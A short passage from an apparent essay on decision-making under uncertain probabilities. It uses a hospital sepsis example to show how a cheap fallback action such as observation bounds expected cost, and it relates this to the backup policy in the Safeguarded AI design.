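A better null action may help more than either. Suppose the hospital can keep the patient under observation, which costs 3 if the patient is healthy and 5 if the patient is septic. The expected cost is then 3.2 to 4.2, so even interval dominance rejects intensive care, which has an expected cost of at least 4.4. The choice between observation and sending the patient home is still undecided, but defaulting to observation has an expected cost at most 1.2 higher than the better of the two. When sending the patient home was the default and intensive care the only alternative, the default's expected cost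 could be up to 7.6 higher. The backup policy in the Safeguarded AI design serves the same purpose for machines that cannot just stop.
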